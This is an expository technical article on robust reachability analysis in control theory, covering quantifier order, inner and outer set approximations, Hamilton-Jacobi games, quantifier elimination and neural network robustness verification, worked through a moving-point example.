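# Robust reachability with alternating quantifiers: defining and enclosing robust sets for control systems and neural networks

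## Reachable sets, quantifiers and guaranteed bounds

Reachability analysis, a part of control theory and formal verification, computes which states a system can reach from a set of starting points, given its equations of motion. Robust reachability analysis requires results to hold for every possible value of the quantities in those equations that the designer cannot control, such as wind, friction and sensor error. These requirements combine "there exists" with "for all", and the order of the two phrases changes the meaning. For example, a requirement may state that there exists a steering command that brings the vehicle close to its destination for all winds up to a given strength. Researchers can rarely compute exactly which states satisfy such a statement, so they compute two sets, one guaranteed to lie inside the true set and one guaranteed to contain it.

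### A system and what it can reach

The state of a system is the list of numbers that its equations update over time, such as the position and velocity of a car. The initial state x0 is not known exactly, only that it lies in a set X0. The designer chooses the control u from a set U but has no control over the disturbance w, which comes from a set W. If the equations have exactly one solution for each choice of x0, u and w, then a function φ(t; x0, u, w), called the flow, gives the state at time t.

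In practice, controls and disturbances vary with time, so quantifying over them means quantifying over functions, which is much harder than quantifying over numbers. Goubault and Putot (2023), in *Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems*, avoid this difficulty by holding both constant over short time steps. A control signal over a bounded horizon is then a finite list of numbers.

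A simple example is a point moving along a line with velocity u + w. Its flow is φ(t; x0, u, w) = x0 + t(u + w). Let x0 lie in [-0.1, 0.1], u in [-1, 1] and w in [-0.2, 0.2]. The rightmost position the point can reach at time t = 1 is 0.1 + 1 + 0.2 = 1.3, and by symmetry its reachable set is [-1.3, 1.3].

That answer is optimistic, because the point only gets to 1.3 with a helpful disturbance. Goubault and Putot (2019), in *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, build on definitions by the control researcher Ian Mitchell to separate several notions of "reachable":

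- The maximal reachable set holds every state z that some initial state and some inputs lead to. For the moving point it is [-1.3, 1.3].
- The robust reachable set holds every z such that, for each disturbance, some control and some initial state lead to z. With w fixed, the point can get anywhere from w - 1.1 to w + 1.1. Only the values in [-0.9, 0.9] belong to all of these intervals as w runs over [-0.2, 0.2].
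- The minimal reachable set holds every z that the system can reach whatever all the inputs are, with only the initial state free to adapt. Here it is empty, since an initial position that varies by 0.1 cannot make up for inputs that add up to anything from -1.2 to 1.2.

The minimal set lies inside the robust set, which lies inside the maximal set. Each also has a version that contains the states reached at any time up to t, called a reachable tube or flowpipe.

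The modeller partly decides which quantities count as controls. In one example from the 2019 paper, a controller sets a car's acceleration from its velocity and its distance from a reference position, using two gains known only to within 0.05. Goubault and Putot compute the states reachable for some values of both gains, those reachable for all values of both gains, and those reachable when one gain acts as a control and the other as a disturbance.

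### Quantifiers as an order of moves

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there exists". A quantifier prefix is an ordered list of these symbols in front of a condition, and it can be read from left to right as a game between two players. One player picks a value at each ∀ and tries to make the condition fail, while the other picks a value at each ∃ and tries to make it hold. Both see all earlier moves. The statement is true exactly when the ∃-player has a winning strategy, meaning a rule for choosing values that makes the condition hold whatever the opponent picks. The entry *Logic and Games* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this reading to the logician Leon Henkin in the late 1950s, with a precedent in Charles Peirce's lectures of 1898.

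Such a rule is a function of the opponent's earlier moves. The formula ∀x ∃y R(x, y) is true only if there is a function f, called a Skolem function, such that R(x, f(x)) holds for every x. With the longer prefix ∀x ∃y ∀z ∃v, the strategy consists of two Skolem functions, one giving y from x and the other giving v from x and z. When ∃ comes first, there is no earlier move to react to, so the Skolem function is a constant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Independence Friendly Logic* (2009) notes.

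A small example, which Goubault, Herath Mudiyanselage and Putot (2026) use in *Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control*, has both variables in [-1, 1]:

∀x ∃y, x + y = 0.

This is true. The Skolem function is y = -x, and -x always lies in [-1, 1] when x does. Now swap the quantifiers:

∃y ∀x, x + y = 0.

This is false because no single y cancels every x. Once the ∃-player commits to y, the ∀-player can answer with any x other than -y, such as x = 1, or x = 0 if y = -1.

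If x is a disturbance and y a control, the true statement describes a controller that measures the disturbance before acting, and the false one describes a controller that must choose its action without knowing the disturbance. A proof for the second controller also holds for the first, because a constant is a special case of a function. The converse fails, as the example shows. The definition of the robust reachable set above is permissive because ∀w comes first, so the control, and even the initial state, may depend on w. Goubault and Putot remark that classical robust control uses the opposite order. For the moving point, that order gives an empty set, since one fixed x0 and u cannot reach the same z under two different disturbances. Many requirements therefore add a tolerance after the disturbance, which gives the pattern ∃∀∃.

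In a game of finite length, one of the players always has a winning strategy, so if a statement is false, the ∀-player has one. Exchanging every ∀ and ∃ and negating the condition gives the negation of a statement. For example, the negation of ∃y ∀x, x + y = 0 is ∀y ∃x, x + y ≠ 0, and the ∀-player's reply just described is a Skolem function for this negation.

### Boxes, ranges and interval arithmetic

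Computations must use sets that a computer can store. The simplest is a box, a product of intervals, one for each variable. For example, the set of initial positions and velocities [-0.1, 0.1] × [0, 0.1] is a box in two dimensions. Each interval [a, b] has a centre (a + b)/2 and a radius (b - a)/2.

The range of a function f over a box X is the set of all values f(x) for x in X. A maximal reachable set is the range of the flow over the boxes of initial states and inputs. For example, the range of f(x) = x² - x over [2, 3] is [2, 6], because f increases on that interval from f(2) = 2 to f(3) = 6.

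Interval arithmetic bounds a range without any such insight into the function. It replaces each operation on numbers by one on intervals:

- The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower endpoints to the sum of their upper endpoints.
- The difference runs from the first interval's lower endpoint minus the second's upper endpoint to the first's upper endpoint minus the second's lower endpoint.
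- For the product, multiply each endpoint of one interval by each endpoint of the other. The smallest and largest of the four results are the new endpoints.

Applied to x² - x with x = [2, 3], the rules give [4, 9] - [2, 3] = [1, 7]. This contains the true range but is wider, because the subtraction pairs 4 (the square of 2) with 3, as if the two occurrences of x could take different values. If the function is rewritten as (x - 1/2)² - 1/4, x occurs only once and the same rules give the exact range, [2.25, 6.25] - 0.25 = [2, 6]. Most functions cannot be rewritten this way. The software also rounds lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up, so rounding errors can widen the result but never invalidate it.

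### What inner and outer approximations prove

An outer approximation of a set is a computed set guaranteed to contain it. An inner approximation is a computed set guaranteed to lie inside it, and the two together form an enclosure. Both guarantees are quantified statements. An interval Z is an outer approximation of the range of f over X if ∀x ∈ X ∃z ∈ Z, f(x) = z. It is an inner approximation if ∀z ∈ Z ∃x ∈ X, f(x) = z. Interval arithmetic gives outer approximations. Testing many values of x gives neither kind, since the samples may miss extreme values and leave the gaps between them unchecked.

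Suppose the target is a set of unsafe states. If an outer approximation of the reachable set misses the target, the system is proved safe. If it overlaps the target, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that the system never reaches. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022) points out that users normally do not know how far the computed outer approximation is from the exact set, so they cannot tell a real violation from a spurious one. An inner approximation can prove that a violation is real, because the system can reach every state in it, including any unsafe ones.

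*Inner- and outer-approximation of general quantified expressions*, which Goubault and Putot presented in a course on the verification of control systems, gives an example with a two-variable system controlled by a small neural network. The first variable was required to stay below 1. The outer approximation extended past 1, which signaled a possible violation. The inner approximation also extended past 1, which proved the violation.

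When the target is desirable, the roles of the two approximations are reversed. An inner approximation that contains the whole target shows that the system can reach every point of it, and an outer approximation that does not intersect the target shows that the system can reach none of it. The meaning of "can reach" depends on the quantifiers that define the set. A point in an inner approximation of the maximal set is reachable for some control and some disturbance, so reaching it may require a favorable disturbance. A point in an inner approximation of the robust set is reachable under every disturbance, with a control that may depend on the disturbance.

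### Bounds from the slope

Inner approximations look harder to get than outer ones, because one has to show that the function actually attains every value in the interval. For a function of one variable, a bound on the slope is enough. Let f have a continuous derivative on an interval with centre c and radius r, and suppose that the size of the slope, |f′(x)|, stays between L and U on the whole interval. Then

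[f(c) - Lr, f(c) + Lr] ⊆ range of f ⊆ [f(c) - Ur, f(c) + Ur].

The outer half follows from the mean-value theorem: f(x) - f(c) equals f′(s)(x - c) for some point s between c and x, and this product is at most Ur in size. For the inner half, suppose L > 0. The derivative is then never zero, and since it is continuous, it cannot change sign. Suppose it is positive. Then f rises by at least Lr from the left end to the centre, and by at least Lr again from the centre to the right end. So f is at most f(c) - Lr at the left end and at least f(c) + Lr at the right end, and because it is continuous, it takes every value in between.

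For x² - x over [2, 3] the centre is 2.5, the radius is 0.5 and f(2.5) = 3.75. The slope 2x - 1 lies between 3 and 5. Goubault and Putot obtain

[2.25, 5.25] ⊆ range ⊆ [1.25, 6.25],

and the true range [2, 6] does sit between the two. With this enclosure one can say that f never takes the value 7 and does take the value 4. It leaves 1.5 and 6 undecided, although the function takes one of them and not the other.

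Splitting [2, 3] in half tightens both approximations. On [2, 2.5], the same calculation gives the inner approximation [2.0625, 3.5625] and the outer approximation [1.8125, 3.8125]. On [2.5, 3], the inner approximation is [3.8125, 5.8125] and the outer is [3.5625, 6.0625]. f also takes the values in the small gap between the two inner intervals, because it is continuous on [2, 3]. Combining the halves therefore gives the inner approximation [2.0625, 5.8125] and the outer approximation [1.8125, 6.0625]. This rules out the value 1.5 but leaves 6 undecided.

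If the slope may be zero, L is 0 and the inner approximation shrinks to the single value f(c). For x² over [-1, 1], the inner approximation is just the point 0 and the outer approximation is [-2, 2], while the true range is [0, 1].

The inner approximation is computed from outer bounds on the value at the centre and on the slope. If f(c) is only known to lie in [p, q], because of rounding or because f has no explicit formula, the inner interval becomes [q - Lr, p + Lr], which is smaller but still valid (and empty if q - p exceeds 2Lr). The approximation can therefore be computed for flows, which seldom have an explicit formula, from bounds on one central trajectory and on the sensitivity of the flow to each input. With several variables, each contributes a term of this kind, and the terms of universally quantified variables narrow the interval while the others widen it.

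### ReLU networks and local robustness

A feed-forward neural network is also a function from a list of numbers to a list of numbers, so the terms for ranges apply to it too. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU has no derivative at zero and is flat for negative inputs, which makes lower bounds on the slope hard to find; Goubault and Putot restrict their inner approximations for network controllers to differentiable functions such as the sigmoid.

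A network that classifies images computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. It is locally robust at a reference input y, with radius ε, if it predicts the same class for every input within distance ε of y as it does for y. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write this as a statement with a single ∀, over the perturbed input, in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. For example, suppose a network with one input x scores class A by max(0, x) and class B by the constant 0.5. At x = 1 it predicts A. With ε = 0.4, the score of A stays in [0.6, 1.4], above B's score of 0.5, so the network is locally robust there. With ε = 0.6 it is not, because it predicts B at x = 0.4.

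Verification tools mostly compute an outer approximation of the network's outputs and check whether it satisfies the requirement. If it does not, the violation may be a false alarm, so Fukuda and colleagues describe running the network on the suspected counterexample. One input that really changes the prediction refutes robustness, and its output is in effect a single-point inner approximation. In the annual competition for such tools, a tool that reports a violation when others disagree must likewise produce a valid counterexample, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and "unknown" carried no penalty.

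## Writing a requirement as a quantified formula

A requirement such as "the vehicle reaches the loading bay despite the wind" becomes a formula once the designer decides which quantity stays free, what the controller knows when it acts, and how much error in time or position is acceptable. Different decisions give different sets, some of them empty. We can show this by hand for the point moving along a line. Its position at time t is x0 + t(u + w), with x0 in [-0.1, 0.1], u in [-1, 1] and w in [-0.2, 0.2], and the deadline is T = 1.

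### Free outputs and free starting points

The free variable is the one without a quantifier, and the solution is the set of its values that make the statement true. If the output z is free, the task is a quantified reachability problem, which is to find every z for which z = f(x1, ..., xk) holds under a given quantifier prefix.

If a starting point or an input x is free instead, the designer first fixes a goal set G of acceptable outputs, then looks for every x such that f(x, p) ∈ G holds under a prefix for the remaining variables p. The solution is a robust input set. Goubault and colleagues treat this as the inverse problem. One of their examples is the set of initial states from which a system can robustly reach a region G:

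{x0 ∈ X0 | ∃u ∀w ∃s ∈ [0, T], φ(s; x0, u, w) ∈ G}

Suppose the moving point must be in G = [0.8, 1.3] at exactly t = 1, and the controller cannot measure the wind. Some u must satisfy both x0 + u - 0.2 ≥ 0.8 and x0 + u + 0.2 ≤ 1.3, so x0 + u must lie in [1, 1.1]. Since u is at most 1, such a u exists exactly when x0 ≥ 0, and the robust input set is [0, 0.1].

The condition f(x, p) ∈ G contains an implicit existential quantifier, since it means ∃z ∈ G, f(x, p) = z. This ∃z comes last in the prefix, so the landing point z may depend on the wind. One therefore cannot find a robust input set by computing a robust reachable set and checking whether it overlaps G. In the example, the controller can always reach G, even though it can reach no single z in G under every wind.

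### What the controller knows

A control's ∃ goes after the quantities the control may depend on and before all the others. Swapping neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind does not change the formula's meaning, so only the alternations between ∀ and ∃ determine which quantities each control may depend on.

The table lists prefixes that are common in control, with their solutions for the moving point. All but the last follow patterns that Goubault and Putot describe.

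| Prefix for z = φ | What the controller knows | Set of z |
|---|---|---|
| ∀w ∃x0 ∃u, at t = 1 | The wind | [-0.9, 0.9] |
| ∃x0 ∃u ∀w, at t = 1 | Nothing about the wind | Empty |
| ∃x0 ∃u ∀w ∃s ∈ [0, 1] | Nothing about the wind, but the arrival time s may vary | [-0.9, 0.9] |
| ∃x0 ∃u ∀w ∃δ ∈ [-0.2, 0.2], at t = 1 | Nothing about the wind, but the point may miss z by up to 0.2 | [-1.1, 1.1] |
| ∀x0 ∃u ∀w ∃s ∈ [0, 1] | The starting position only | [-0.7, 0.7] |
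| ∃u ∀x0 ∀w ∃s ∈ [0, 1] | Neither the starting position nor the wind | [-0.7, -0.1] and [0.1, 0.7] |

The order ∀w ∃u fits a quantity whose value is available to the controller before it acts, such as a payload that the crew weighs before take-off. The order ∃u ∀w fits disturbances that nobody can observe, as Goubault and Putot (2019) remark.

The last two rows show how knowing the starting position affects which targets can be reached. If x0 is known, the controller can steer towards z. Even against the worst wind, the point covers a distance of 0.8 by the deadline, so it can reach any target in [x0 - 0.8, x0 + 0.8]. The intersection of these intervals over all x0 is [-0.7, 0.7]. If x0 is unknown, the targets between -0.1 and 0.1 are excluded, because the point may start on either side of them and no single fixed u works for both sides.

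In the first four rows, the initial state is quantified with ∃, so the formula requires only that some suitable starting position exists. This is appropriate if the designer chooses the starting position, or if the question is only whether a state is attainable at all, but not if a vehicle might start anywhere in X0. Goubault and Putot note that one could split the initial condition into a controllable part and a disturbance part, but in the 2019 paper they use Mitchell's definitions, which have ∃.

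### Why ∃∀ with an equation is nearly always empty

The second row of the table is empty because no u gives the same output z = f(u, w) for every disturbance w. Few systems have a control setting that makes the output independent of the disturbance, so the row would be empty for most other systems too.

For affine functions the condition is easy to state. Let f(x1, x2) = a + b·x1 + c·x2, with both variables in [-1, 1], x1 as the control and x2 as the disturbance. In their course slides, Goubault and Putot, in *Set-based methods for the analysis of dynamical systems*, compare the two orders:

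- ∃x1 ∀x2, z = f(x1, x2) has no solution unless c = 0. If c = 0, the disturbance has no effect and the set is [a - |b|, a + |b|].
- ∀x2 ∃x1, z = f(x1, x2) has the solution set [a + |c| - |b|, a - |c| + |b|] when |c| ≤ |b|, and no solution otherwise.

The second formula comes from an intersection, like the moving point's [-0.9, 0.9]. The intervals of radius |b| around a + c·x2, taken over all values of x2, intersect in the values within |b| - |c| of a. A control with more influence than the disturbance can therefore cancel it, but only if the control can depend on the disturbance's value.

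For affine functions, then, the two orders give either the same set or an empty set for ∃∀. Nonlinear functions allow a case in between. The slides use

f(x1, x2) = (x1² - 1)·x2 + x1,

again on [-1, 1]. The disturbance x2 has no effect when x1² - 1 = 0, so the control has two settings that switch it off, x1 = 1 and x1 = -1. They produce the outputs 1 and -1, and the ∃x1 ∀x2 set is {-1, 1}. With ∀x2 ∃x1 the set is the whole interval [-1, 1]. For any fixed x2, the output is -1 at x1 = -1 and 1 at x1 = 1, and by continuity it takes every value in between. No other value is possible for every x2, because at x2 = 0 the output is just x1.

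A set such as {-1, 1} is also hard to compute. Goubault and colleagues point out that guaranteed numerical methods generally give an empty inner approximation when the solution set has zero measure, meaning no length, area or volume. If an engineer writes an exact equation after an unmeasured disturbance, the solution set will usually be either empty or one that these methods cannot confirm.

### Tolerance in time and space

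The remedy is to add a variable with an ∃ after the disturbance, so that something can still adapt. A time tolerance lets the moment of arrival vary:

∃x0 ∃u ∀w ∃s ∈ [0, T], z = φ(s; x0, u, w)

The formula only requires the trajectory to pass through z at some time s by the deadline, and nobody has to choose s or know it in advance. With x0 = 0.1 and u = 1, the point moves at a speed between 0.8 and 1.2 depending on the wind, so it always passes 0.9 at some time between t = 2/3 and t = 1. By symmetry, and with smaller controls for closer targets, the set is [-0.9, 0.9], the same as for a controller that knows the wind. However, the arrival time is uncertain, and the point does not stop at z.

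The time window must be wide enough, because even at full control the slowest trip takes 1.5 times as long as the fastest. The set for a window [τ, 1] is therefore nonempty only if τ is at most 2/3. With the window [0.5, 1], the set consists of [-0.9, -0.3] and [0.3, 0.9]. With [0.8, 1], it is empty again. The window [0, 1] also counts every initial position as reached at s = 0, which may not be what the designer meant.

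A space tolerance keeps the time fixed and allows a miss of up to d:

∃x0 ∃u ∀w ∃δ ∈ [-d, d], z = φ(T; x0, u, w) + δ

For the moving point, the set is empty when d is below 0.2, because the wind alone can move the point by 0.2 in either direction. At d = 0.2 the set jumps to [-1.1, 1.1], and for larger d it is [-(0.9 + d), 0.9 + d]. The values of z in the set are targets that the point may miss by up to d. For example, if the controller aims for 1.1 with d = 0.2, the point will end up somewhere between 0.9 and 1.3.

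In several dimensions, a requirement may need tolerances in both time and space. A later arrival can make up for a headwind but not for a crosswind, which pushes the vehicle off its path. For a vehicle moving in two dimensions, Goubault and Putot combine a free arrival time with small tolerances on the sideways position and the heading.

### Several stages, several trajectories

Longer tasks give longer prefixes. Suppose a vehicle must pass through a region S1 before time T1 and then continue to a final state between T1 and T2. For two legs, the motion-planning formula in the slides becomes

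{z2 | ∃u1 ∀x0 ∀w1 ∃t1 ∈ [0, T1] ∃z1 ∈ S1 ∃u2 ∀w2 ∃t2 ∈ [T1, T2],
z1 = φ(t1; x0, u1, w1) and z2 = φ(t2 - t1; z1, u2, w2)}

The controller chooses u1 without information about the starting position or the wind w1. The vehicle then passes through some point z1 of the region at time t1, and the controller chooses u2 only after that. The prefix allows u2 to depend on every variable quantified before it, but the second leg depends only on z1 and t1, so the controller can choose u2 from a position fix and a clock reading at the waypoint. If ∃u2 moves to the front, next to ∃u1, the formula describes a plan fixed entirely in advance. Each further waypoint adds two alternations.

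Other requirements compare two runs of the same system. Engineers often want small differences in the input to cause only small differences in the output. The slides express one version of this with a distance as the free output:

{z | ∃x0 ∃δ ∈ [-ε, ε] ∀u ∃v ∀w ∃t ∈ [T1, T2],
‖φ(t; x0 + δ, v, w) - φ(t; x0, u, w)‖ = z}

The two runs start at most ε apart in each coordinate. The second control v may depend on the first control u, and both runs meet the same disturbance w. Because x0, δ and t have an ∃, the formula describes distances that occur for some pair of starting points at some time. A guarantee for all pairs and all times needs ∀ in those places and an upper bound η in place of the equation:

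∀x0 ∀δ ∀u ∃v ∀w ∀t, ‖φ(t; x0 + δ, v, w) - φ(t; x0, u, w)‖ ≤ η

For the moving point, this holds with η = ε, because the second controller copies the first, the shared wind cancels, and the distance stays at |δ|. The requirement changes if the formula uses two disturbance symbols, w and w′, both with a ∀ after v. Each run then has its own wind, and the smallest possible η over one unit of time rises to ε + 0.4.

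Formulas in temporal logics, which are formal languages for requirements about time, translate into quantifier prefixes in the same way. Goubault and Putot note that "always between a and b" becomes ∀t ∈ [a, b] and "eventually between a and b" becomes ∃t ∈ [a, b]. "Reach the goal and stay there until T" becomes ∃s ∀t ∈ [s, T]. If the arrival time may depend on the wind, ∃s must come after ∀w.

### Values, signals and feedback laws

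All these formulas quantify over finitely many numbers, but a real controller is usually a feedback law, a rule that maps each measured state to a control at every moment. The formulas hold u and w constant over short steps, which leaves several things out.

One omission is the controller's reaction within a step. Suppose the wind can take one value in the first half of the time interval and another in the second. A plan fixed at the start still needs a space tolerance of 0.2. If the controller measures the position halfway through and then chooses the second control, the prefix becomes ∃u1 ∀w1 ∃u2 ∀w2 ∃δ. The controller can then correct the error from the first half, so it needs a tolerance of only 0.1. With N equal steps, the necessary tolerance is 0.2/N and the set of z is [-(0.9 + 0.2/N), 0.9 + 0.2/N]. A controller that learned the wind of each step just before that step would need no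 tolerance, and its set would be [-0.9, 0.9] for any N. The first set approaches the second as N grows.

Kurzhanski and Varaiya (2002) studied this limit in general in *On Reachability Under Uncertainty*. They considered controls that follow a fixed plan between isolated moments of correction, in versions with and without advance knowledge of the disturbance. They found that as the number of corrections tends to infinity, both versions lead to the same kind of feedback control, which does not anticipate the disturbance. A finite prefix with many alternations thus approximates feedback, but requires a longer formula.

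Fast disturbances are another omission. In their 2019 paper, Goubault and Putot restrict control signals to piecewise polynomials. This is safe for an inner approximation because the full set of controls can reach anything a smaller set can. Restricting the disturbance in the same way is unsafe, because a guarantee against piecewise-constant wind does not automatically cover gusts within a step. Their effect has to be bounded separately.

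In *Reachability under uncertainty and measurement noise*, Kurzhanski and Varaiya (2005) let the controller correct its plan from noisy measurements of the state. A quantifier prefix can express such measurements as ∀y ∃u ∀e ∀w, where the control u may depend on the measurement y but not on the sensor error e, and the true state is y - e. A single line of quantifiers cannot express every pattern of information, though. If one controller knows only w1 and another knows only w2, any linear order that lets each use its own measurement also lets the later controller use the earlier one's.

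A designer who already has the form of a feedback law can avoid the problem by quantifying over its coefficients, as with the two gains of the car controller in the previous section. A trained neural network used as a controller has no free coefficients and becomes part of f.

### The differential-game view

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability handles reactions directly. It treats the problem as a game in continuous time between the controller and the disturbance, and it quantifies over strategies instead of values. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, define the states from which the disturbance can force the system into an unsafe set G0 at the end of the game:

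{x | ∃γ ∀u(·), the trajectory from x under u and γ[u] ends in G0}

Here u(·) is a whole control signal, and γ is a strategy that turns it into a disturbance signal. The strategy must be non-anticipative: if two control signals agree up to some time, the resulting disturbance signals must agree up to that time as well. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) and other recent work keep this rule, under which the disturbance may react to past and present control but cannot anticipate future control. The disturbance therefore keeps a small advantage, which *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes as the ability to respond after observing the current control action. Real disturbances such as wind do not observe the controller. Bansal and colleagues instead explain the assumption by noting that, among all possible disturbances, one will happen to be the worst for the chosen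 control, and the guarantee has to cover it.

To compute this set, one picks a function g that is zero or negative exactly on G0, for example the signed distance to G0. The disturbance player tries to make g small at the end and the controller tries to make it large. Let time run from t < 0 to 0. The value V(x, t) is the final g when both play optimally from state x at time t, and it solves the equation

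∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) = 0, with V(x, 0) = g(x),

where f now stands for the right-hand side of the equations of motion. The unsafe states are those where V is at most zero. The control that attains the maximum at each state and time gives a feedback law, which a proof of a quantified formula does not automatically supply. The quantifiers survive as optimizations: Bansal and colleagues give the rule of thumb that ∃ becomes a minimum and ∀ a maximum. When the target is desirable, the controller minimizes and the disturbance maximizes.

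For the moving point with a desirable target, the optimization is min over u of max over w of p(u + w), where p is the slope of V. It equals -0.8|p|, so the controller can close the distance to the target at a guaranteed speed of 0.8. Swapping the minimum and the maximum gives the same result because u and w are added. This is why the two sets with N corrections become equal in the limit, although ∃u ∀w and ∀w ∃u give such different sets over a whole unit of time.

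Even with feedback, a controller cannot always satisfy an exact equation. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) corrects theorems that researchers had used to identify winning states from the value function. In one counterexample, a point starts at 0 and must end at exactly 0. Its velocity is the sum of the control and the disturbance, which both range over [-1, 1]. The value function is 0, so the controller should win according to the older theorem. But the disturbance player can wait an instant to see which way the control first pushes, then push the same way at full strength until the end. To return to 0, the control would have had to push the other way at full strength from the start, which contradicts how it began. Hirsch and colleagues conclude that targets should be open sets, which exclude their boundary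 and so never consist of a single point. They add that practitioners need not worry much about the correction, but it matters for anyone who writes a target as an equation.

The method's main weakness is the amount of computation it needs. The standard approach solves the equation on a grid over the state space, so the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For a small system whose safety depends on continuous feedback, the game is the more faithful model. For larger systems, or for requirements with many kinds of variables, finite prefixes are easier to handle, provided that someone checks what the discretization leaves out.

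### Errors of order and their symptoms

A quick way to catch several mistakes is to widen a variable's interval and check how the solution set changes. The set can only grow or stay the same if the variable has an ∃, and can only shrink or stay the same if it has a ∀. If greater uncertainty about the initial position enlarges the robust reachable set, the formula has ∃x0 where the designer meant ∀x0.

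If an exact equation with an unmeasured disturbance has a large solution set, the quantifier for the control probably comes after the one for the disturbance. A reader can check this by choosing a point z in the set, fixing one control value for it, and simulating several disturbances. If the trajectories miss z and each disturbance needs a different control to reach it, the proof covers only a controller that measures the disturbance.

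If ∃δ is wrongly placed before ∀w, the designer must choose the allowed error before the wind is known, and the set for the moving point stays empty however large the tolerance is. Computing the ∃u ∀w set separately for each arrival time s and taking the union causes the same problem, because this amounts to moving ∃s in front of ∀w. For the moving point, each of these sets is empty except the one at s = 0, so the union contains only the initial positions, [-0.1, 0.1], instead of [-0.9, 0.9].

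Splitting an interval can cause a similar failure. Goubault and colleagues return to the true statement ∀x ∃y, x + y = 0 on [-1, 1] and split the interval of y into [-1, 0] and [0, 1]. The statement is false for each half, because a positive x needs a negative y and a negative x needs a positive y. If every piece fails although the whole statement should hold, the search has fixed the piece before x is given.

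Shorthand for signals hides an error that is harder to notice. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021) defines its unsafe states with the prefix ∃d(·) ∀u(·) ∃t, where d is a disturbance signal rather than a strategy. Taken literally, this prefix makes the disturbance player commit to the whole signal first and lets the controller plan with full knowledge of it. Suppose that control and disturbance both range over [-1, 1], that their sum is the velocity, and that being within 0.1 of the origin at time 1 is unsafe. Starting from 0, a disturbance that reacts with d = -u keeps the point at the origin, so 0 is an unsafe state. But the controller can escape any signal fixed in advance by pushing in the direction of the disturbance's average, so the literal formula classifies 0 as safe. In practice, the error shows up as a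 controller that works in simulations with prerecorded disturbances but fails against an opponent that reacts.

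## Why the exact set is hard to compute

For the moving point, a few lines of arithmetic gave the exact solution set. For most systems nobody can compute that set, for reasons that depend on the function f. If f is a polynomial, an exact method exists, but its running time grows very quickly with the number of variables. If f is the flow of a differential equation, it is rarely a polynomial, so the exact method can only be applied to a polynomial approximation of f. If f is a ReLU network, the formula contains no products of unknowns, but the number of cases can double with every neuron.

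### Eliminating quantifiers from polynomial formulas

Quantifier elimination turns a formula with quantifiers into an equivalent formula without them. For example, ∃x, x² + bx + c = 0 is equivalent to b² - 4c ≥ 0. Applying it to a quantified reachability problem leaves conditions on z alone that describe the exact set.

Alfred Tarski found the first algorithm that does this for every formula built from real polynomials. Goubault and Putot note that nobody uses it in practice because it requires too much computation. George Collins published the first practical algorithm, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, in 1975. We can follow its steps on the range of x² - x over [2, 3], which is the set {z | ∃x ∈ [2, 3], z = x² - x}.

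1. **Projection.** In the plane with coordinates z and x, draw the curves where x² - x - z, x - 2 and x - 3 are zero. Then find the values of z at which the picture changes, because a curve turns back or two curves cross. The parabola turns back at z = -1/4, crosses the line x = 2 at z = 2 and crosses x = 3 at z = 6.
2. **Sampling.** These three values divide the z-axis into seven cells: the three points themselves and the four open intervals around them. Within a cell, the curves keep the same order along the x direction, so a single value of z can represent the whole cell.
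3. **Lifting.** For each sample, solve for x and test the formula. At z = 4 the roots are about -1.56 and 2.56. The second lies in [2, 3], so the formula holds for every z between 2 and 6. At z = 0 the roots are 0 and 1, so it fails throughout that cell.

The formula is true in three of the seven cells (z = 2, 2 < z < 6 and z = 6), which together make up [2, 6]. This shows that 6 belongs to the range, which could not be settled with the slope bounds in the first section. For a ∀, the test must succeed in every cell above the sample, not just one. With more variables, the algorithm projects them away one at a time, starting with the innermost quantifier, and then lifts in the reverse order.

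The projections make the running time grow quickly. Each one compares every pair of polynomials, so m polynomials produce roughly m²/2 new ones, with degrees up to the square of the old degree. The next projection squares both numbers again. Starting from degree 2, four projections can lead to degrees 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. In the worst case, the running time is therefore doubly exponential, meaning that the number of variables appears in the exponent of an exponent. Both free and quantified variables count, so each extra output or disturbance makes the problem harder.

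### A test on a vehicle with three state variables

Goubault and Putot tried exact elimination on a small model of a vehicle with position (x, y) and heading θ. The vehicle drives at speed 1, the control a is its turning rate, and a disturbance b pushes it along the x-axis:

ẋ = cos θ + b, ẏ = sin θ, θ̇ = a.

The initial x and y lie in [-0.1, 0.1], while the initial heading, a and b all lie in [-0.01, 0.01]. The formula has the ∃∀∃ pattern with a time tolerance:

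∃a ∃x0 ∃y0 ∃θ0 ∀b ∃t ∈ [0, 0.5], (x, y, θ) = φ(t; x0, y0, θ0, a, b)

They replaced the flow with low-degree polynomials plus two variables for the approximation error. They then passed the resulting formula, which had eight quantified variables and three free ones, to Mathematica's Reduce command.

The joint query for x, y and θ timed out. Goubault and Putot then queried each coordinate separately. On a laptop, the query for x took about 25 seconds and gave [-0.1, 0.595], the one for y took 12 seconds and gave [-0.10875, 0.10875], and the one for θ took 0.05 seconds and gave [-0.015, 0.015]. The upper bound on x is easy to find by hand, but the general algorithm does not use such shortcuts. The vehicle starts at 0.1 at best and, against the worst disturbance, advances at speed 0.99 for half a unit of time, reaching 0.1 + 0.495 = 0.595.

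The product of the three intervals is a valid outer approximation, because if a state (x, y, θ) satisfies the joint formula, the same choices of a, x0, y0, θ0 and t satisfy the formula for each coordinate. It is not an inner approximation, because the separate queries may be satisfied by conflicting choices. For example, x = -0.1 and θ = 0.015 each satisfy their own query, but no state in the true set has both. Reaching x = -0.1 requires t = 0, because this is the leftmost starting position and the vehicle immediately moves forward, while θ = 0.015 requires t = 0.5, because the heading takes all the available time to grow that much.

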